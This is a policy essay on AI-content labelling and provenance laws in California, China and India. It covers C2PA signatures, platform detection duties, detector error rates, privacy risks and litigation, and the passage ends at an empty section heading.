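The federal government opposes many state AI laws. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from January, announced a unit to challenge them in court. In April the department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI is also challenging a California law on disclosing training data, which a district court refused to suspend, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure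 Law Helps Consumers*. Neither case concerns the AI Transparency Act, but xAI argues in Colorado that the state is unconstitutionally compelling speech, and a company could make the same argument against compulsory labels. In Congress, a draft bill from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

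### Hidden disclosures without visible ones

The original Act required companies to offer users a visible label for AI-generated pictures, and to add a hidden disclosure whether or not the user wanted one. Senate Bill 1000 removed the visible option, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, worried that people who got used to visible labels would assume anything without one was authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to see where content comes from. The loss is probably small, because anyone who wanted to deceive people would have declined the label.

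The hidden disclosure must name the company and the AI system, give the date and time, show whether the system created or altered the content, and include a "unique identifier". It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Unlike the EU's rules, the requirement does not cover text.

The Act doesn't specify what the unique identifier should identify. The identifier could be a random number for each file. But if the company logs which account produced each file, investigators could use that number to find the customer, much as they could with an account number in a watermark. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, discourages including privacy-sensitive information.

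The disclosure could reveal some people's disabilities. People with motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy may speak through an AI-generated voice, and Disability Rights California told legislators that labels could misrepresent their speech as synthetic and expose their condition. It asked for an exemption. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Becker feared that dishonest companies would abuse one. Legislators settled on an exemption until 2029. After that, the hidden disclosure must state whether the system is mainly assistive technology. This makes it clearer that a person chose the words, but anyone who reads the disclosure can also infer that the speaker probably has a disability.

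The Act goes further than the EU's on downloadable models. A site that hosts them may not knowingly offer a system that adds no disclosure. This should make generators that don't mark their output harder to find, although someone can still download a compliant system and delete the code that adds the mark.

### The free checking tool

Every company that makes a covered generator must give the public a free way to check whether its system created or altered a file. People can upload the file or supply a link, and the company may direct them to another organisation's tool. The tool reports what it finds about the system that made the file. It may show personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed to include it, after a warning that nobody can remove it from copies already in circulation.

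Companies may not collect or keep personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they check, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. They also may not require such information for access. The trade association TechNet complained that companies need some of this data to maintain their tools. Google requires people to sign in before they use its SynthID detector, which seems to conflict with this rule. Google could reply that the Act allows reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use, and that accounts stop attackers from making unlimited checks.

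These are good protections for a journalist who checks a leaked picture. They offer less protection to the person who made the picture, because they restrict only what one company's tool displays. If the file contains personal information in an ordinary C2PA record, anyone can read it with other free software.

### How a camera signs a photograph

The Act names no technology, but it requires disclosures to work with widely recognised standards, which in practice favours C2PA. Nikon, Leica and Sony already make cameras that support it. A C2PA camera signs a photograph in five steps:

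1. It writes short statements, called assertions, about the picture, such as which model took it and when.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file and stores this as another assertion. Unlike a perceptual hash, a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes.
3. It hashes every assertion and lists the results in a document called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key.
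5. It attaches the assertions, the claim and the signature to the file, along with a certificate in which an authority confirms whose key it is. An outside service may add a time stamp.

If *H* is the hash function and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the assertions, then:

claim = *H*(*a*₁), *H*(*a*₂), …, *H*(*a*ₙ)

signature = Sign(secret key, claim)

To check the photograph, a program verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate and recomputes all the hashes. It also checks that the certificate comes from a trusted authority and has not been revoked. Changing the date in the record would alter one hash, and changing the picture would alter another. The certificate normally belongs to the maker of the camera or software, not to the photographer, so the signature means that a company such as Nikon or Sony vouches for its device.

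Even a small crop means the file no longer matches the hash in its record. An editing program that supports C2PA writes a new record that includes the old one, describes the crop and carries the program's own signature. A viewer then has to trust the program as well as the camera. A program without C2PA support may delete the record or leave the old one in place, where it no longer matches the file.

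Uploading causes the same problem, since most platforms compress pictures. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that this breaks the match even if the picture looks the same. C2PA therefore also allows a watermark or perceptual hash to connect a picture to its record. This link survives compression, but an attacker may be able to make a different picture that leads to the same record.

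Even a valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true. Someone can photograph an AI-generated image on a good screen, and the camera will correctly sign the result as a photograph. The camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a signature can't stop people from posting a genuine picture of one war with a caption about another.

### What platforms must read

From January 2027, large platforms in California must detect whether the content they distribute has provenance data. They must tell users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made or captured by a camera, name the AI system or device, and let users inspect the details. They may not knowingly remove a digital signature or information about the system if it is technically feasible to keep it.

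The Act requires only a limited kind of platform checking. The platform reads information attached to the file and doesn't have to guess whether an unmarked picture is synthetic. The required check therefore can't give a real photograph an AI label merely because its texture is unusual, although a platform may also choose to run a classifier that could make that mistake. The platform can ignore marks that don't follow a widely adopted standard, which probably includes many companies' private watermarks. The Act also doesn't require the platform to remove anything or report anyone.

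This restraint means platforms will miss a lot of AI-generated media. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18% of AI image generators used labels like C2PA's. The Act should raise that share, but anyone who wants to pass off an AI picture as real can remove the attached record by posting a screenshot of the picture instead.

### Whether messaging apps count

The Act defines a large online platform as a "public-facing social media platform, file-sharing platform, mass messaging platform" or independent search engine. The service must have had more than two million monthly users in the past year and distribute content to people who didn't help create it. A mass messaging platform is a direct messaging service that lets people "distribute content to more than 100 users simultaneously".

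WhatsApp allows groups of up to 1,024 people and Signal up to 1,000, so both appear to meet this description. Apple's iMessage, which limits groups to 32, does not. An early draft of Assembly Bill 853 would have covered any sufficiently large messaging platform, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators narrowed the bill to certain types of service, but the duty to detect provenance data applies to content distributed on the platform, and the Act doesn't distinguish between a post to a thousand people and a photograph sent to one friend.

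A messaging company could reasonably argue that "public-facing" applies to everything in the definition and that private chats aren't public, but the wording is ambiguous. The Act makes no exception for end-to-end encryption. Its phrase about technical feasibility limits only the ban on removing records, so a company couldn't use it to avoid the duty to detect them.

An encrypted messenger could still comply with the law without weakening its encryption. Its servers can't read a record inside an encrypted photograph, but the recipient's app can, after decrypting the message. The app could verify the signature against a list of trusted authorities already on the phone and show the recipient a label, without reporting the result to anyone else.

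That check would run in the same place as a client-side scanner, and it would examine every incoming picture whether or not anyone was under suspicion. But it would be much harder to misuse. The app would look for a record of how the picture was made, not for what it shows, and the list of trusted authorities can be public because it contains nothing illegal. If a government added an authority to that list, the app would trust more signatures but still wouldn't find photographs of a protest. To turn the label reader into a scanner, a government would have to require new functions to recognise forbidden content and report it. Legislators may find it easier to ask for those functions once every messaging app has to inspect incoming files.

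The privacy of this arrangement depends on the app checking pictures without contacting a server, which it can do if it reads only the records attached to them. But platforms must also detect provenance data that is "otherwise associated with" content, which could include records that a company stores elsewhere and finds through a watermark. To look up such a record, the app would have to send a query about a privately received picture to an outside server, and the server's operator could then learn which pictures a person was receiving.

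Many messaging apps also shrink photographs before sending them, so the file no longer matches its signed hash. The sender's app could solve this by adding a new record for the smaller copy, as an editing program does, but that would attach the messaging company's certificate to its users' private pictures.

### Nikon revokes its certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a software update. Within weeks, photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. The Z6III has a multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a picture on the memory card with a new one. Horshack started with an unsigned picture from another camera and added a nearly black exposure. The result looked like the original and carried a valid Nikon signature. The same method could have worked on an AI-generated image in the right file format.

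Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked all the certificates it had issued. The camera signed a false statement because Nikon's engineers had overlooked one of its ordinary features, not because Horshack had stolen a key or broken any cryptography.

Revocation was the right response, but it also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. A program that checks for revoked certificates will now reject the signatures on their genuine pictures along with those on any fakes. Nikon couldn't solve this by accepting signatures from before a certain date, because the flaw had existed since the service began. A newspaper that had relied on such a signature to defend a disputed photograph would have lost that evidence.

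### When the record and the watermark disagree

Someone can attach a misleading record to an AI image without a faulty camera. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta. They then signed each image with a C2PA record that described it as the work of a photo editor and left out the field for AI generation, which C2PA doesn't require. All 500 images had valid signatures, and the watermark detector identified all of them as synthetic.

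The researchers submitted one image to the public Content Credentials website with different records. The site described the image as AI-generated when the record was honest and as edited by a human when the record was misleading. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the certificate, which the researchers had issued to themselves. A certificate from a recognised company would have prevented the warning.

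The contradiction was also detectable after ordinary handling. The team compressed the watermarked images, cropped them or imitated the effect of a screenshot before signing them. Their detector counted a watermark as present if at least 75% of its bits were correct, and every image had at least 90% correct. They then tested a rule that flags any file with an AI watermark and a valid record that doesn't mention AI. The rule classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

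That perfect score is limited evidence, because the researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew which detector to use. The test also included only 500 images without a watermark, so finding no false positives is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, a platform that checks 100 million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 600,000 of them. The true rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to show that.

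A contradiction also doesn't prove that a picture is fake, because people can use AI tools to put a watermark on a real one. If someone signs that picture in an ordinary editing program, the file will look just like one of the researchers' fakes. A platform should therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to look for the original, not as grounds for removing the picture.

Catching these contradictions would also take more checking than California's law requires. The platform would have to run watermark detectors on the pixels of every signed picture, instead of only reading the attached record. This is a modest step for public posts, but an encrypted messenger would need a copy of each company's detector on its users' phones, where attackers could study it. A less intrusive solution, which Nemecek and colleagues also suggest, is to make editing programs look for a watermark before they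 sign a picture.

### What a signed photograph can give away

A photograph's metadata can include the exact time and place it was taken, the device and the photographer's name. These details make a news agency's picture more credible, but they may endanger somebody who films soldiers at a checkpoint. If only four people were standing on a street corner at 14:32, the time and phone model may be enough to identify the one who filmed.

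The certificate can identify someone even if the record contains no name. A photographer whose camera uses the same certificate for every picture might post pictures of football matches under her own name and a picture of police violence anonymously. Anyone could compare the certificates and see that the same camera took both. The yellow dots on printed pages created a similar risk, but C2PA records are easier to read because the standard is public and designed to let anyone check them.

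Removing the dangerous details after the picture has been signed can stop the signature from matching the file. The file's hash covers everything except the C2PA record, so it covers the ordinary metadata where phones store their location. A photographer whose editing program doesn't support C2PA therefore has to choose between a verifiable photograph that shows where she was and a safer one that appears tampered with.

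People who avoid signing altogether may face more suspicion as signing becomes common. Suppose that 10% of the pictures of a protest are fake. At first no camera signs its pictures, so a viewer who knows nothing else should give any one of them a 10% chance of being fake. Later, 80% of the genuine pictures have signatures and the fakes still have none. The unsigned pictures now consist of the fakes and the remaining genuine ones:

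share of unsigned pictures that are fake = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36%

The chance that an unsigned picture is fake has more than tripled, although the people who took the real ones have done nothing differently. Almost two-thirds of the unsigned pictures are still real. The extra suspicion would fall on people who have old or cheap phones or who turned signing off for their own safety. California's rule will apply only to devices first produced for sale from 2028, so honest people will keep posting unsigned photographs for many years.

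Senator Becker worried that visible AI labels would make people trust unlabelled pictures too much. Labels for camera pictures could have the opposite effect. A platform can reduce both errors by telling users that an unsigned picture has no information about its origin, and by not ranking it below signed ones.

### Signing without a name

Defenders of C2PA reply that a record doesn't have to contain the dangerous details, because location and names are optional. The disclosure California specifies for cameras contains only the manufacturer, the device's name and version number, and the date and time, with no location, serial number or owner's name. Users must also be able to choose whether to include the disclosure, and platforms don't have to keep or display personal information.

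These are real protections, but they depend on the device's settings. Many people never change a default, and a witness may remember the setting only after taking the picture. A manufacturer can also add fields beyond those the law requires.

C2PA allows some details to be redacted later. Because the camera signs a list of hashes instead of the assertions, a program can delete one assertion and leave the signature valid. The program adds a record of the removal. The hash of the deleted assertion remains, so someone might guess a short entry, such as the name of a town, by hashing possible names until one matches. The standard lets software prevent this by adding random data to an assertion before hashing it. Redaction protects only people who know they need it and have suitable software, and it doesn't change copies that others have already downloaded.

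A newsroom can also protect a source's identity by checking the signed original, removing the identifying details and publishing a copy under its own signature. Readers then rely on the newsroom's reputation instead of the signature from the source's camera. The source has to trust the newsroom to keep the original safe, and a witness without a newsroom contact can't use this method.

The more ambitious reply is to make the signature itself anonymous. Google's Pixel 10 phones, which went on sale in 2025, use a new key and certificate for every picture, so nobody can link two pictures by comparing certificates. Cryptographers have also designed group signatures, which prove that one of many approved devices signed a file without revealing which one. If the football photographer posted her picture of the police with either kind of signature, viewers could check that it came from a genuine camera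 without connecting it to her other work.

Anonymity makes it harder to deal with a compromised device. If someone extracts the key from an identifiable camera, the manufacturer can revoke just that camera's certificate. But if nobody can tell which camera signed a picture, the manufacturer may have to either tolerate the fakes or revoke a whole group, as Nikon did. Designers can reduce the damage by using small groups or certificates that soon expire, but smaller groups also make each photographer easier to identify.

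## China's duty on platforms to find and label AI content

California only requires platforms to read records already in files. China also requires them to label posts without a record when they detect other signs of AI generation, so a classifier's mistake can put an AI label on a person's own work.

The rules, usually called the Labelling Measures in English, took effect on 1 September 2025. Their official text is 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies, including the police ministry. The CAC says the rules should help people recognise false information and establish which content is generated, who generated it and where it came from. The first aim is to warn the audience, while the last two concern tracing.

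### Visible labels and hidden metadata

A company that offers a generator must add a visible label wherever its output might confuse or mislead the public, as with cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic scenes. 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), the compulsory national standard behind the Measures, requires the label on a picture to state that AI generated or synthesised it, sit at an edge or corner, and have letters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side. It also requires a video to show its label for at least two seconds, and allows sound recordings to carry either a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short).

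Generated files also need a hidden label in their metadata, whether or not they could mislead anyone. The standard defines seven fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company that runs the generator |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from that company |
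| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes the item |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

No field holds the user's name or account number. The Measures also encourage companies to add hidden watermarks, but don't require them, because the CAC considers them technically difficult and possibly expensive.

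The hidden label is ordinary text. A company can protect it with a digital signature in the first reserved field, but may leave that field empty. Without a signature, anyone with basic software could write "1" into the metadata of a genuine photograph, and a platform couldn't tell from the label that it was false. The Measures forbid such forgery. A C2PA record is harder to fake because it always needs a signature.

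### How a platform decides

Article 6 of the Measures gives platforms a sequence of checks:

1. The platform looks for a hidden label in the file's metadata. If the metadata clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform adds a notice beside the post that it is AI-generated.
2. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the notice tells viewers that it may be.
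3. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice tells viewers that it is suspected to be AI-generated.

In all three cases, the platform then writes the status, its own name or code and its own item number into the file.

Graded labels are a sensible way to show uncertainty, but the grades reflect the kind of evidence more than its strength. Platforms label content only "possibly" AI-generated when the user says it is, although few people would say so falsely. "Suspected" covers both a picture with "AI-generated" printed in the corner and one that a classifier flagged for its odd texture.

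If a platform wrongly flags a photograph as suspected AI content and writes "3" into its metadata, that label can also remain when someone downloads the copy and posts it elsewhere. The second platform shouldn't treat the photograph as confirmed AI content, since the strongest notice is only for metadata that clearly identifies content as generated. But the Measures don't specify how it should handle another platform's suspicion.

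Experts disagree about whether platforms have to search for unmarked AI content. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), a study of the first ten months of enforcement, describes active detection as compulsory. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, wrote in February 2026 that it isn't compulsory, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The wording of Article 6 favours Yu's reading. It sets out what a platform must do once it has detected traces of AI generation, but not how thoroughly it must search, and unlike India's rules, it doesn't require platforms to verify users' declarations.

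In practice, a platform that stopped looking for AI content would risk punishment. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that regulators punished three platforms in April 2026 for breaking the labelling rules. The social media platform Rednote had already promised to improve its detection, add missing labels itself and restrict the distribution of AI posts whose authors hadn't declared them, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026).

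The Measures refer to "published" content and to notices for the public, which suggests that they concern posts rather than private messages. But they don't explicitly exempt messages. WeChat, China's main messaging app, doesn't use end-to-end encryption, so encryption wouldn't prevent its operator from checking private messages.

### Unlabelled output and real names

Under Article 9, a company may supply output without the visible label if its user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling. An advertiser might want this to avoid a large "AI-generated" notice across a poster. The company must keep logs for at least six months, including who received the output. (The unofficial English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) mentions the logs but omits the recipient.) The hidden label stays in the file, and the customer must declare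 the AI content when posting it.

Some companies sell this exception. Qian found that Dreamina, an image and video generator from ByteDance, puts visible labels on free users' output but lets paying customers avoid them. Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance service for customers abroad, adds no visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network.

The Measures don't mention real-name registration, but China's Cybersecurity Law has required publishing and messaging services to verify their users' identities since 2017. Courts hold users responsible for accounts verified in their names. *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章* (费, 2026) describes a case in which a man lent his account to someone who used it to promote pornography. The Beijing Internet Court refused to lift the ban on the account because he had registered and verified it in his own name.

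Together, these rules could let investigators trace the item number in a picture to an account and then to a verified name, much as California's unique identifier might lead to a customer. This is an inference. The Measures require a unique number for every item and logs of who receives output without a visible label, but they don't require companies to store the number and the recipient together. They do tell companies to share label information to help prevent and fight crime, and Xinhua describes the metadata as "for tracing responsibility".

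Before the Measures, rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar media, required companies to add hidden labels and keep logs, as Conventus Law explains. Those rules took effect in January 2023. The new Measures add a common format that any platform can read, and require logs for unlabelled output to include the recipient.

The trail is also easy to break, because a screenshot removes the metadata. To save money, the designers kept details of only the most recent platform. Suppose someone generates a cartoon of an official and posts it on Weibo, and a stranger copies the file to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. If the metadata survives, it will list Douyin, and Weibo's item number will be gone. But the generator's number will remain, and could lead to the person who made the cartoon.

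### Missed videos and removal tools

After four months, AI companies had labelled more than 150 billion items, and platforms had added notices to more than 220 million, according to Yu. In an official survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels worked as a warning. Yu also believes the rules have left less room for false information. Labels became common quickly, but these figures don't measure how often they were correct or how much AI content had none.

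The CAC took its first major enforcement action in February 2026. It ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items over missing labels, according to Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*. Later that month, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote. In early June, Qian found many more there and on WeChat's video channels. These were spot checks, so they can't show what share the platforms miss. But people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, so even a small share would be a large number of videos.

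Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible labels, and free programs on the code-sharing site GitHub do the same, although the Measures forbid anyone to supply tools for maliciously removing labels. Some AI companies even offer services that remove the labels from their own pictures.

Once the labels are gone, platforms depend on classifiers and human reviewers. Small AI edits to real photographs are especially hard to detect. Qian cites a test in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% on real photographs edited with AI.

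A platform's business partly determines how hard it looks for AI content. Rednote presents itself as a community of real people, and from January to April it dealt with over a million cases of AI misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. Qian suggests that platforms that earn money from traffic may have a reason to tolerate synthetic content.

### People flagged as machines

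Many Rednote and Weibo users complain that the platforms have labelled their writing as AI-generated, often because they followed a popular template. Digital artists have had the same trouble, and some now livestream their drawing to prove the work is their own. Qian argues that such mistakes also increase evasion, because honest people start looking for ways to avoid the detectors.

Neither the Measures nor the standard sets a maximum error rate. In *AIGC检测结论和研究者真实的智力劳动发生冲突 该由谁来甄别、如何复核？* (周 and 马, 2026), Liu Xiaoming, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, says that current algorithms for detecting AI text are mostly 80 to 90% accurate. Rednote receives about 9 million posts a day. Suppose one in ten is AI-generated, none carries a label, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of AI posts and 90% of human posts. It would flag 810,000 AI posts and 810,000 human posts a day, so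 half its flags would be wrong.

The same report describes how unstable these tools can be. Universities use them to check students' work, and some bar students with high scores from defending their theses. One student's own thesis proposal scored 22.4% for suspected AI content, while a text AI had just written scored zero. Other students saw a paper's score rise from 10% to 80% after small edits. Li Tong, a data scientist at Renmin University, treats a score as a probability, not proof, and warns that false alarms are common in translations and second-language writing. Platforms may use better detectors, but they often have to judge much shorter texts, which contain less evidence.

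### A user takes a platform to court

A user surnamed Tang posted a short written answer on a platform that requires people to declare AI content. The platform decided that Tang had used AI without declaring it, hid the answer and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform, lost, and sued in the Beijing Internet Court.

The platform told the court that software had identified the text as AI-generated and a human reviewer had confirmed it. It refused to explain how, on the grounds that its algorithm was a trade secret. According to the court's own summary, *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (北京互联网法院, 2026), the judges accepted that the platform could check for AI content under its contract with users. But they thought it unreasonable to demand drafts of an answer written on the spot. They said the platform had to justify its decision because it controlled the algorithm and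 the results. It hadn't, so the court ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records.

The court didn't have to establish who wrote the answer. The ruling therefore helps other users, since few people can prove that they wrote a short text themselves. It also means that a platform can't defend a decision just by reporting that a person agreed with the software.

The Measures would have required only a notice that the answer was suspected AI content. The platform imposed the harsher penalties under its own rules. The Measures provide no appeal procedure, so a wrongly flagged user depends on the platform's complaints process and then the courts. 上游新闻's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) reports that the judges have advised platforms to give reasons for their decisions, offer convenient appeals and start with milder penalties.

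Chinese users do sue over platforms' penalties. The court received 2,970 such disputes in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026, according to 费. They range from livestreaming to shop refunds, and the court hasn't published a separate figure for AI labels. A lawsuit is a lot of effort to undo a one-day ban, so most people whose content is wrongly labeled probably put up with it.

### From AI labels to other targets

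Missing labels were one target of a larger campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026. In the first phase, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and removed over 6 million items, according to 网信中国's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), a CAC statement. In the second phase, they had removed another 5.61 million items and penalised 49,000 accounts by September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The totals mix unlabelled content with fraud, pornography and other material, so they are a poor measure of how well labelling works.

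Some of the targets had little to do with deception. The CAC's statement on the second phase, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (中国网信网, 2026), lists accounts that used AI to make absurd versions of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June the regulator announced penalties for AI-made false information that it said had damaged the military's image. A correct AI label would not necessarily have protected such posts, because the authorities objected to the content itself.

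The labelling rules didn't give platforms the power to remove posts. Since March 2022, separate rules on recommendation algorithms have required platforms to keep a library of features for recognising "illegal and undesirable" information. Platforms were therefore already searching public posts for forbidden subjects when the Measures required them to look for AI content too.

More worryingly, the CAC said that during the campaign Douyin, Weibo, Tencent and other platforms had enlarged their libraries of faces and voiceprints, and that platforms had introduced real-time face checks. Xinhua describes the libraries as a way to identify manipulated faces and cloned voices. They could protect people from impersonation, but software that compares videos with a library of faces can also find genuine videos of a particular person. The CAC didn't say whose faces the libraries contain. The Measures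 don't require such libraries, and a platform that only read metadata would have no use for them.

Labelling rules also cover videos made without AI. Since May 2026, anyone who posts a short video has had to choose one of six labels: fiction, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion, or no label needed. The rule is meant to make every video's source traceable and somebody accountable for it, according to 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026). When the broadcaster tested 12 platforms a few weeks later, JD.com and Baidu still let users post without choosing a label.

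崔 (2026), in *短视频内容标注不规范？*, reports that in about two months platforms removed more than 241,000 videos for breaking this rule and added or corrected labels about 1.275 million times. The published examples were staged scenes, such as a delivery rider's invented hardships, and not AI videos. This is scope expansion of a kind, since there is now a duty to declare opinions as well as a duty to declare AI content. But the regulator introduced the six labels through a separate order, they depend mainly on what users declare, and the AI detectors did not have to change.

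Some Chinese scholars want platforms to go further. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told the broadcaster that platforms should recommend fewer vulgar, staged or divisive videos and more that debunk rumours or explain science and law. In *Leading international practices in labeling AI-generated content*, Zhang Linghan, also a law professor, supports the labelling rules because they help users recognise synthetic material and regulators trace it. Zhang expects future rules to require that labels be "sufficiently reliable", not merely present.

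Yu's plans for the system include digital watermarks and hidden labels that every platform can recognise. If the watermarks carried the item number, people could no longer prevent a picture from being traced to its maker just by taking a screenshot.

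## India's duty on platforms to verify what users upload

Since 20 February 2026, India has required large social media platforms to ask users whether a picture, video or sound recording is synthetic, and to check the answer before the post appears. The duty to check goes beyond China's rules, which require platforms to act on signs of AI generation if they find them.

The duty comes from the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), which amend India's 2021 rules for online services. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published them in the official gazette on 10 February, so they are law. They can be confused with the draft MeitY circulated in October 2025 or the further changes it proposed in March 2026. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published in the gazette on 26 February, corrects a reference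 to criminal law in the final text.

The rules apply to intermediaries, the Indian legal term for services that receive, store or transmit material for other people. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects intermediaries that exercise due diligence from liability for what their users post, a protection known as safe harbour. The new rules add to the due diligence requirements but set no fixed fine. A platform that ignores them can lose safe harbour, and victims or prosecutors could then take it to court over its users' posts.

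### What counts as synthetic

The rules cover pictures, video and sound, but not text. Material counts as "synthetically generated information" only if someone created or altered it "artificially or algorithmically" with a computer, it looks or sounds real, and it shows a person or event in a way that people would probably take for a real one. A cartoon of a minister falls outside this definition. A convincing AI picture of an empty beach probably does too, because it shows neither a person nor an event.

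The draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), would have covered any information, including text, that a computer had created or changed and that seemed authentic. SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021*, from an Indian digital-rights group, objected that this could include sharpening a photograph or summarising a document. The ministry narrowed the definition and excluded:

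- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or compression, that doesn't materially change the meaning of the original;
- routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, unless the result is a false document;
- the use of computers only to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original.

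MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, the ministry's Q&A on the rules, adds that blurring faces or number plates doesn't make a video synthetic.

These exclusions protect ordinary users, but they make the category harder for software to recognise. The definition doesn't mention AI, so an AI-content detector may miss a politician pasted into a crowd with ordinary photo software, which counts as synthetic information, and may flag a cartoon made with an image generator, which doesn't. Whether an edit changed a picture's meaning also depends on the original, which the platform usually doesn't have.

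### From declaration to label

The duty to verify applies to social media services with at least five million registered users in India. Rule 4(1A) requires such a platform to take three steps before it displays, uploads or publishes anything:

1. It asks the user to declare whether the material is synthetic.
2. It uses "appropriate technical measures", such as automated tools, to verify the declaration, taking account of the material's nature, format and source.
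3. If either the user or the check confirms that the material is synthetic, the platform adds a clear and prominent label.

Companies that offer generators have separate duties under rule 3(3). They must put a prominent label on lawful synthetic pictures and video, and a spoken notice at the start of sound recordings. The ministry dropped a draft requirement that the visible label cover at least 10% of a picture. Companies must also embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible. They may not help users remove these marks, so they can't offer an option to export a file without its metadata, according to the ministry's questions and answers.

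The identifier has to identify the company's tool, not the user. But if the company logs which account made each file, someone could use the identifier to trace the file to a person, as they could in California.

SFLC.in doubted that the ministry could regulate generators as intermediaries. It argued that the government would first have to amend the Act, because ChatGPT produces its own material rather than carrying other people's. Dhruv Garg of the Indian Governance & Policy Project told MediaNews4U that treating generators as intermediaries gives them a plausible claim to safe harbour. If so, a rule meant to make AI companies more responsible could help them avoid liability for what their models produce.

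### Why platforms have to check every upload

People who want to pass off a fake as real will say that it isn't synthetic. A platform already has to label posts that users declare synthetic, but to find false declarations it must check everything users say is real, which is most of what they upload. Checking a sample would not be enough because, according to the rule's official explanation, platforms are responsible for ensuring that no synthetic material appears without a declaration or label.

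The explanation requires only "reasonable and proportionate" measures, so how thoroughly platforms must check each file is open to argument. In the ministry's example, a platform asks the user "AI-generated: Yes/No" and then checks the answer using metadata or "detection signals". A platform could therefore argue that it need only read provenance records and look for known watermarks. It would still examine every file but, as in California, it would miss most fakes whose makers had removed those marks. If a court expected platforms to find these fakes too, platforms would have to run AI-content detectors.

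The rule on liability makes this choice risky. A platform fails in its due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that breaks the rules. If "knowingly" applies to all three verbs, a platform keeps safe harbour when its detector makes an honest mistake. If it applies only to "permitted", a platform could lose safe harbour over a fake it never noticed. The ministry's questions and answers repeat the phrase almost word for word and don't settle which reading is right. SFLC.in thought the risk of liability for failing to act would lead platforms to monitor too much and censor posts in advance.

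The new rules contain no penalty for labelling a real video as synthetic, so a cautious company has a reason to set its detector to flag too much.

WITNESS (2025), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, cited the EU's Article 50 and California's law to the ministry as examples of good practice. Neither requires platforms to verify what users say about their posts. *Trust, Traceability and Transparency* (2026), a paper from the American Chamber of Commerce in India (AMCHAM India), calls the intent of the final rules "sound" but says that several provisions raise operational and legal questions.

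### How often the labels would be wrong

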